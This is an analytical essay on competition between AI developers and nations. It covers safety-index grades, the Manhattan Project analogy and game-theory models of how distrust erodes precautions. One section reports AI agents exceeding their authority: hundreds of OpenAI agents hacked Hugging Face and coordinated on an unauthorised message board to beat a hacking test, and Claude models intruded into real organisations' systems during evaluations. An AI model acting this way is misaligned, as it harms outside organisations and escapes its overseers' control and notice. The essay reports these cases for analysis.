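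People have since left Anthropic on principle. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, posted in support of Coxon. Axios quotes Hubinger as saying that the company is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Each of these founders may have been right about the company he left or feared, and each new company may have been safer than the one before. But in 2015 Altman was worried about one developer, and by 2024 there were four more, all started by people who had helped to found or run OpenAI.

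### The United States and China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that the Chinese won't pause and went on to say, as Axios reports, that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". He was describing what China might do with a lead, and said nothing about how carefully Chinese companies test their models. Evidence that they were careful would not reassure him, and a controllable Chinese AGI might worry him more than a faulty one. Musk's fear of DeepMind was similar. When developers and officials call a rival unsafe, they often mean that they would not trust it with the power AGI would bring.

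Bessent was also predicting how China would respond if the United States paused. China's rapid progress does not test that prediction, because the United States is racing too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, both countries should prefer mutual restraint, and each would race only if it believed the other would. They assume that governments are rational and understand what superintelligence could do. On those assumptions, the two countries are in a stag hunt, and confidently stating that the other side won't stop makes a race more likely.

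Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They recommend that the United States improve safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. They find talk of a race mainly in America, where President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has stressed the importance of slowing geopolitical rivals.

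Chinese officials often talk about AI safety. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver needs reliable brakes to accelerate with confidence, and six months later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind in a race has an obvious interest in asking everyone to cooperate.

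The evidence on China's rules and companies is more mixed. Companies must register chatbots with a regulator before offering them to the public, and the tests for registration cover political content as well as other harms. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments. But DeepSeek's founder says openly that he is aiming for AGI, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that neither DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud nor Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, had published a full safety framework. The reviewers thought the companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation, and called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

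A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States that Treasury Secretary Bessent makes about China. The Trump administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race, and it restricts China's access to advanced chips. The official could also quote Bessent as evidence that the Americans won't pause.

### How outsiders grade the developers

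The most detailed public comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, such as how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and whether it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They graded companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its domain scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

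| Company | Country | Score | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
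| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Some developers are evidently right that some rivals take less care. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and thought Mistral's leaders consistently downplayed the most serious risks.

The scores support the case for Anthropic less than they appear to, because its likely replacements at the front, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored only 0.38 and 0.65 points lower. Anthropic's distance from a perfect score is four times its lead over OpenAI. Both companies got a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

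Nationality is a poor guide to safety too. The Future of Life Institute calls inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one." The three best companies are American or American-owned, but two Chinese companies did better overall than xAI. The same two also beat Meta on current harms, a category that includes models' performance on safety tests.

The index has serious weaknesses, several of which the institute admits. It depends on what companies disclose, so the institute cannot reliably distinguish a company that does little from one that publishes little, and has to assume that official reports are true. The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. That may be because careful companies are also more open, but answering the survey is itself one of the indicators. xAI skipped the survey for the first time since the index began, and its grade fell from D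 to F.

Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute organised. A developer that thinks the statement is mistaken therefore loses credit for disagreeing with the institute. The institute also chose the panel and keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed. But the institute seems unlikely to be biased towards Anthropic, since its president signed the statement condemning the company.

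eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also warns that a good grade for procedures does not certify how safely individual models perform in use. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that a newer tracker, which looks at behaviour directly, found large differences in how leading models act as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. This supports the developers who fear less careful rivals, at least where those rivals release open models.

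### The Hugging Face incident and the milder ones

OpenAI led the index's risk assessment domain, but a few weeks after the evidence cutoff, its agents attacked Hugging Face. At first only one or two agents seemed to be involved, but METR's investigation found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days in July. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They were trying to find a way past a common test of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

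Anthropic responded by searching the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs, rather than treating this as proof that OpenAI was the careless one. On July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. According to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, neither Anthropic nor the organisations had detected anything at the time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other developers to carry out similar reviews.

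The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another case on August 4. During its tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas in the three earlier incidents the models got online because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. In all four cases the testers had intentionally switched off the model's safeguards against hacking.

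Amodei calls the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere similar to OpenAI's but less severe, and wants every leading developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. OpenAI's incident was more severe, because hundreds of agents working together for days are more alarming than three separate intrusions. OpenAI's agents also had to break out of an isolated environment first, but that difference does not clearly favour Anthropic, whose models did not need to break out because their environment was already open to the internet.

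The two companies were much more alike in failing to notice incidents. OpenAI missed an attack for a week, and Anthropic missed its three incidents until a rival's misfortune prompted it to look. An outsider would also have difficulty ranking developers by number of incidents, because a company that never searches its records won't find any to report. Developers with no known incidents may be safer than Anthropic or may simply have looked less hard.

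### Why beliefs about rivals go wrong

Secrecy gives developers a distorted view of each other. Suppose two companies each take ten precautions and publish six. Each knows about all ten of its own but only six of its rival's, so each thinks it is clearly more careful. Either could correct this by assuming that its rival keeps as much private as it does. Companies also hide their failures, which should make rivals look safer than they are. But journalists report breaches and rarely report a year without one, so the news that gets out is more often bad.

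People also tend to rate themselves above average. In a 1981 study by the psychologist Ola Svenson, 88% of the American participants considered themselves safer drivers than the median member of their group. Later researchers found that the tendency is stronger for vague qualities, because people choose the definition that suits them. A slow driver thinks safe driving means keeping to the speed limit, while a fast one thinks it means having quick reactions. People can also rate themselves below average at skills they know are hard, such as juggling.

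"Safety" in AI is a vague term, and developers define it differently. For Musk it meant truth-seeking, and for the founders of Safe Superintelligence it meant freedom from commercial pressure. Anthropic emphasises research and caution at the frontier, and supporters of open models want nobody to hold too much power. Each developer can therefore sincerely rank itself as the safest by its own definition.

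Developers also overestimate their rivals out of caution. Musk told his colleagues in February 2016 that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He thought the chance that DeepMind would succeed was likely to pass 10% within two or three years, and concluded that OpenAI needed "a high sense of urgency". This is sensible advice for one company, because working harder than necessary is better than risking a loss to a rival it underestimated. But when every company follows the advice, they all hurry to keep up with rivals who are slower than they think.

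Finally, developers benefit from saying that their rivals are worse. In December 2015, when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, he raised their pay. He told Musk that the staff were saying DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side. Musk wrote to the staff that they were outgunned but had "right on our side", and that recruitment was their most important consideration. A company can use the same claim to win over investors and to persuade governments that restricting the company would only help someone worse. The founders' private emails suggest that they believed what they said, but the claim deserves more checking than usual because it is so useful to those who make it.

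Outsiders with access to several companies could do that checking. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, says OpenAI has worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A developer confident that it is safer than its rivals should want such audits, because it would do well in them.

### The race against a German bomb

In a 2015 email, Altman asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Katzke and Futerman note that a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The original project is the best-known case of a race against a rival who turned out to be far behind.

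In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists, its army was funding their research, and outsiders could not tell how far they had got.

They had made little progress. By early 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it handed most of the research back to civilian scientists. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who settled for a modest programme aimed mainly at building a reactor. The programme never produced a working reactor. The Americans expanded their project in the same year, and at its peak it employed well over 100,000 people.

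The Germans misjudged their rivals as well. British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists as they heard the news of Hiroshima in August 1945. The scientists had assumed they were ahead of the Americans, and Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news.

American investigators who followed the Allied armies learned in November 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb, from German research papers they found in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the scientific side of the search, later recalled telling an officer that this was wonderful, because now the Americans would not have to use theirs. The officer replied that if the Americans had such a weapon, they would use it. The United States first tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

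By then the project had other purposes. The war with Japan continued, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded the Soviet Union as the enemy. Learning that the original rival was not a threat therefore changed very little.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. He left at the end of 1944 when he learned that Germany would not build one, but hardly anyone else left. In a 1985 essay, he recalled asking his colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would harm their careers.

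## How distrust between developers lowers safety: the formal models

The United States raced to build a nuclear bomb before Germany, which turned out not to have one. During the race, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the US government to wait for more calculations and tests. The calculations showed that such a disaster was very unlikely, though Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until the first test was over. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) attribute the decision to press ahead partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress.

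Game theorists have modeled races like this one, in which developers give up some safety for speed because they fear a rival. The models can show which beliefs would lead sensible developers to take more risk. They can't be used to estimate how dangerous AGI is, because almost all their numbers are illustrative.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and *μ*. Each team chooses its level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

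A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.4. The less able team wins because it takes fewer precautions, and its AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

The range *m* measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *m* is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point, which rarely changes who wins. If *m* is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of full safety.

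A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the other teams each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is their enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues first model teams that don't know anybody's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since the teams have the same information, they all choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

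To find the equilibrium, consider a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. Whenever it wins instead of a rival, it gets *s* on average instead of *s*(1 − *e*), a gain of *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/*m*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain and the loss are equal:

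*se*/*m* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *m*/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − *m*/(*en*).

| Situation | *n* | *m* | *e* | Safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hostile teams | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Five hostile teams | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Ability matters more | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Less enmity | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% |
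| Half the enmity | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Cutting a precaution improves a team's chance of winning as much with five teams as with two. But the cut makes the winning AI less safe only if that team wins, and with five teams the chance of that is only one in five.

When both hostile teams cut corners, each still wins half the time, as it would if both took full precautions, but half of the wins are now disasters. Neither team can fix this by being careful alone, because it would then lose more often to a rival that still cuts corners.

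### Adding distrust to the model

Enmity measures how much a team dislikes a rival's *success*. But developers also say that their rivals would fail because they would build AGI carelessly. The following extension adds this belief to Armstrong and colleagues' model, which doesn't include it. The extension is not in their paper or any other named here.

Let each team believe that its rivals' precautions work only a fraction *d* as well as its own. If a rival wins with safety *s*, the team expects the rival's AI to be safe with probability *ds*, so it values the rival's win at (1 − *e*)*ds*. It values its own win at *s*. The difference is *s*[1 − *d*(1 − *e*)], where the original model has *se*. Distrust therefore has the same effect as raising enmity from *e* to

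1 − *d*(1 − *e*).

If five teams with *m* = 1 and no enmity trust one another's precautions completely (*d* = 1), they all take full precautions and there is no risk. If each team instead thinks its rivals' precautions work half as well as its own, they behave as if their enmity were 0.5. Safety then falls to 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4, and the risk rises to 60%.

| How well rivals' precautions seem to work (*d*) | Equivalent enmity | Safety | Risk of disaster |
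|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

None of these teams wants to dominate the others, and the table assumes that each team's precautions work as well as that team believes. The danger comes entirely from teams underestimating their rivals' precautions. If those low estimates were correct, and every team's precautions worked half as well as the team believed, the risk in the fifth row would be 80%.

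In this model, a little distrust does no harm. Five teams can discount one another's precautions by a fifth before any team reduces its own, and two teams can discount them by half. Beyond those levels, the risk rises quickly. Five equally careful companies that each take ten precautions but publish only six might judge one another by those six alone. Their *d* would then be 0.6 and the risk 50%.

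Evidence that a rival is careful helps only when a team fears the rival will be careless. When *e* is 1, the equivalent enmity is 1 whatever *d* is, because the team would hate to see the rival succeed even with a perfectly safe AI. Treasury Secretary Bessent's fear of a Chinese lead seems closer to this case, though a credible limit on what either country could do with AGI might ease that fear.

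### What the teams know about each other

Information about capabilities can also change how much risk the teams take. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', strong teams can take precautions, while weak ones drop them to try to catch up. In equilibrium *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and *m* = *e* = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, the mean of the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1. Its safety therefore averages 1/3, and the risk is 67%.

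Now suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to make its safety lower than the leader's safety, *s*, by more than Δ. Its expected utility would then be about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is more than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. With two teams and *m* = *e* = 1, the average gap is 1/3, so the risk is again 67%.

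| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *m* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *m* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. Ignorance is safest in their model because no team knows that it is behind and desperate, or that a rival is close behind. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the model's parameters, as the last two rows show.

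The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a race in which luck matters. If *k* is how decisive the race is, a team's chance of beating its only rival is

1/(1 + exp(−*k* × its lead)).

With a lead of 0.1, a team has a 52.5% chance of winning when *k* is 1 and a 73% chance when *k* is 10, and it is nearly certain to win when *k* is 100. Armstrong and colleagues model the extreme case, in which *k* is infinite.

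More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Making capabilities public leads rivals to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut corners to get ahead if they learn they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is normally safer than private knowledge. An abstract under the paper's earlier title, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as a correction to Armstrong and colleagues.

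It is hard to say how decisive the race to AGI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers then know how to turn resources into progress. By that test, the race might be fairly decisive if AGI comes from enlarging and refining today's models, but it would not be if AGI requires a new method.

They also allow for the loser's technology causing a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as overall safety depends more on the loser, because safety is then a public good. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit, so each leaves more of the work to the other.

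### Two countries choosing once

Abraham and colleagues ask a simpler question than how many precautions to take. In their model, the United States and China each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them will certainly build AGI. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. (In this model *c* is a cost, not a capability.)

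A country that accelerates while the other doesn't raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If *c* is larger, they are in a stag hunt, a coordination game in which each prefers the baseline as long as the other keeps to it.

For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The table shows the average results for shared costs of 10, which is less than this gain, and 40, which is more.

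| Choices | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Only country 1 accelerates | 74, 26 | 44, −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50, 50 | 20, 20 |

With a cost of 10, country 1 gets 74 instead of 60 by accelerating alone, and 50 instead of 26 by accelerating when country 2 does, so it accelerates in either case. With a cost of 40, accelerating alone gives it 44 instead of 60, so it stays cautious if country 2 does. If country 2 accelerates, country 1 still does too, because it gets 20 by accelerating and −4 by staying cautious.

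The second game requires trust. Country 1 should keep to the baseline if its confidence that country 2 will do the same is greater than the gain divided by the cost, which here is 24/40, or 60%. If the cost were 240, 10% would be enough, so the two sides need less trust in each other when both fear the danger more.

The cost in this model is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so accelerating is always the best reply to a rival that accelerates. Abraham and colleagues list this fixed cost among their simplifications. If the second country to accelerate raised the cost from 40 to 70, it would get −10 by accelerating and −4 by staying at the baseline. Staying at the baseline would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and neither country would need to trust the other.

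They also let the countries play for many rounds, with a probability *p* in each round that AGI does not arrive. Until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary progress in AI. If each country fixes its pace at the start, both can keep to the baseline in equilibrium as long as the interim advantage of doing so, over accelerating alone, is greater than

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*].

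In the prisoner's dilemma above, the second bracket is 24 − 10 = 14. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an interim advantage of 1.6 per round can sustain restraint, but the advantage has to be at least 14 if the chance is 50%. On this model, two countries that want an agreement should make it while AGI still seems some way off.

### Which game describes the race

People who say an agreement is impossible usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable because each side would be too tempted to break it and race for a decisive advantage.

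Katzke and Futerman, who see the race as a stag hunt, argue that the prospect of such an advantage makes racing so dangerous. If a rival's project could end a country's ability to defend itself, the country might attack before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

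Katzke and Futerman allow that governments may not put humanity first. In one of their examples, the United States estimates a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds one, accepting a 10% risk to human survival to avoid a 20% risk to the nation. An agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

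The agreement would not have to guarantee compliance. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that breaks the agreement alone gets 2, and the one it deceives gets 0. (This reads their table with the second country's payoff first, as their description requires.) Restraint is then the better choice for a country that thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to keep the agreement. This threshold is low because they chose payoffs that make a race disastrous, so anyone who doubts that a race would be disastrous has no reason to accept it.

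Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower two of its payoffs. Initially, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because it increases several risks, including war and loss of control. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not come to dominate others. A rival could steal the model or sabotage the data centres, and a small lead might not bring military superiority.

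Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Against a rival that holds back, racing and restraint are now both worth 3, but against a rival that races, racing is worth 1 and restraint 0. Racing is never the worse choice, so a country with any doubt about its rival's restraint should still race. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 2, restraint would be better for a country more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. They mention in a footnote that catastrophes such as extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would shift the payoffs toward restraint.

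Their better argument, which is not in the table, is that one country's choice influences the other's. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of racing if we hold back and an 80% chance if we race. With their revised numbers, restraint is then worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. A government that treats its rival's decision as fixed will overlook this influence and may start the race it was preparing for.

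*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, makes the clearest case against describing the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It is a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued that AGI can't be like nuclear weapons. Ash's reason was that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so there is no chance to retaliate. He concluded that deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%".

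In the post's model, winning the race with a safe AI is worth *W*, losing it costs *W*, and a catastrophe costs both sides *D*. Whoever builds first causes a catastrophe with probability *p*. If nobody builds, nothing changes, which is worth 0. Building alone is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, and this is less than 0 when

*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Above this threshold the game is a stag hunt, much as in Grace's model. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%, as Ash thought. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

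The post acknowledges that the hard part is making each side sure of the other, and the model shows how hard that is near the threshold. With the post's payoffs, a side should hold back only if its confidence in the other is above (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). The last column shows what happens if losing the race to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe.

| Probability of catastrophe (*D* = 9*W*) | Game | Confidence needed | Confidence needed if losing costs 9*W* |
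|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 15% | Stag hunt | 63% | 89% |
| 20% | Stag hunt | 44% | 80% |
| 30% | Stag hunt | 26% | 64% |
| 50% | Stag hunt | 11% | 38% |

At exactly 10%, even a completely confident side would be indifferent between building and holding back. The post is right that the fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't affect the threshold. But that fear greatly increases the trust the two sides need. Two governments that each dread being conquered could therefore race even in a stag hunt.

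A commenter on the post pointed out that some people might value winning as much as they fear doom. An elderly leader who expects a superintelligence to cure ageing could have a large *W*, and their threshold might then be 50% or higher.

### When shared ruin drops out of the decision

These arguments imply that a greater danger makes restraint easier. But Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the danger makes no difference once a race is under way.

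Two countries can each deploy an AGI worth *V*, at a cost of *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country *D*. If the winner takes everything, a country that deploys first can expect

*sV* − (1 − *s*)*D* − *I*,

while a country that lets its rival deploy can expect −(1 − *s*)*D*. The catastrophe appears in both expressions, so it cancels out when the country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *sV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

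For instance, let *s* be 80%, *I* be 10 and *D* be 500. Each country will deploy once AGI is worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5, but each expects a net loss from deploying until AGI is worth (10 + 0.2 × 500)/0.8 = 137.5. Tan calls the range between the two values the "suicide region", because countries there deploy despite the expected loss. If *D* doubles to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5, but countries still deploy once AGI is worth more than 12.5.

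Tan presents this as a reply to Abraham and colleagues, in whose model countries choose before a race begins. In Tan's model the race has begun, and each country assumes the other is accelerating. But in RAND's table too, a country whose rival accelerates suffers the shared loss whatever it does, so the loss doesn't affect its decision. The same is true of *D* in the LessWrong post when the other side builds. All three models imply that a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They differ in whether they assume the rival is certain to race, which is the first premise of the "someone else will" argument.

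The cancellation also requires the rival's AGI to be exactly as safe as one's own. Tan relaxes this for countries that think their rivals are less careful. Deploying first is then better when

*sV* + *D* × (own safety − rival's safety) > *I*.

Tan calls the middle term the "saviour premium". In the example with *D* = 500, a country that thinks itself just two percentage points safer than its rival gains a premium of 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. It would deploy even an almost worthless AGI to stop the rival from deploying first. The premium grows with *D*, so a developer that fears catastrophe more and trusts its rivals less will hurry more.

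Tan's model is the published model most similar to the distrust extension above. In both, a low opinion of rivals increases a developer's reward for coming first. The developer responds by taking fewer precautions in the extension and by deploying sooner in Tan's model.

The premium can also be negative. If waiting would give the rival time to raise its safety to 85%, our country would wait until its own AGI was worth 43.75 instead of 12.5. A developer that hurries a rival may give up this benefit of waiting.

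### Races in which firms can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams choose once, and in Tan's, countries make a final decision to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than AI development at full speed. When the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

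Suppose, for example, that the firms' profits grow by 20% a year if both race, that safety advances at half of full speed, and that the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 10% a year without risk, and each firm is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times its current annual profit. If both race and the risk of disaster is a constant 10% a year, each is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1), which is also 5 times its profit. If the risk is 20% a year, racing makes each firm worth only 3.3 times its profit.

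Firms that prefer a slower race may still not get one, because each would also like to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that the outcome depends on the level of risk. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. When it is moderate, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what they expect of each other. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

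Shared ruin matters here, unlike in Tan's model, because each firm expects its own speed to affect the other's. A firm can pause and rely on its rival's wish to avoid a disaster, and the threat of a future race can discourage either firm from speeding up now. Fudenberg and Koh assume the firms care only about profit, and pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

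Pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress. If a rival sees a new capability only when a firm releases it, the firm can build a longer lead before the rival reacts. This differs from what Armstrong and colleagues concluded about information, because a team in their race that learns it has a close rival can only cut its precautions. Firms that can respond to each other over time can use the same knowledge to hold each other back.

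### More competitors, more money

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, the firms spend more of the total on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, each firm expects to lose rather than gain from the arrival of AGI, yet all of them still race. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well race and hope to win. This resembles Tan's cancellation and might explain how some executives can warn of disaster from a technology while investing billions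 in it.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer in a small field, because the firms spend some of the resources on precautions, but they make AGI more dangerous in a field above the critical size. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in one with two or three firms.

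In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm can convince the others that it will go more slowly and spend more on safety, they slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. So a firm that thinks restraint is pointless because others will race might be wrong, even in a market where everyone expects to lose by racing.

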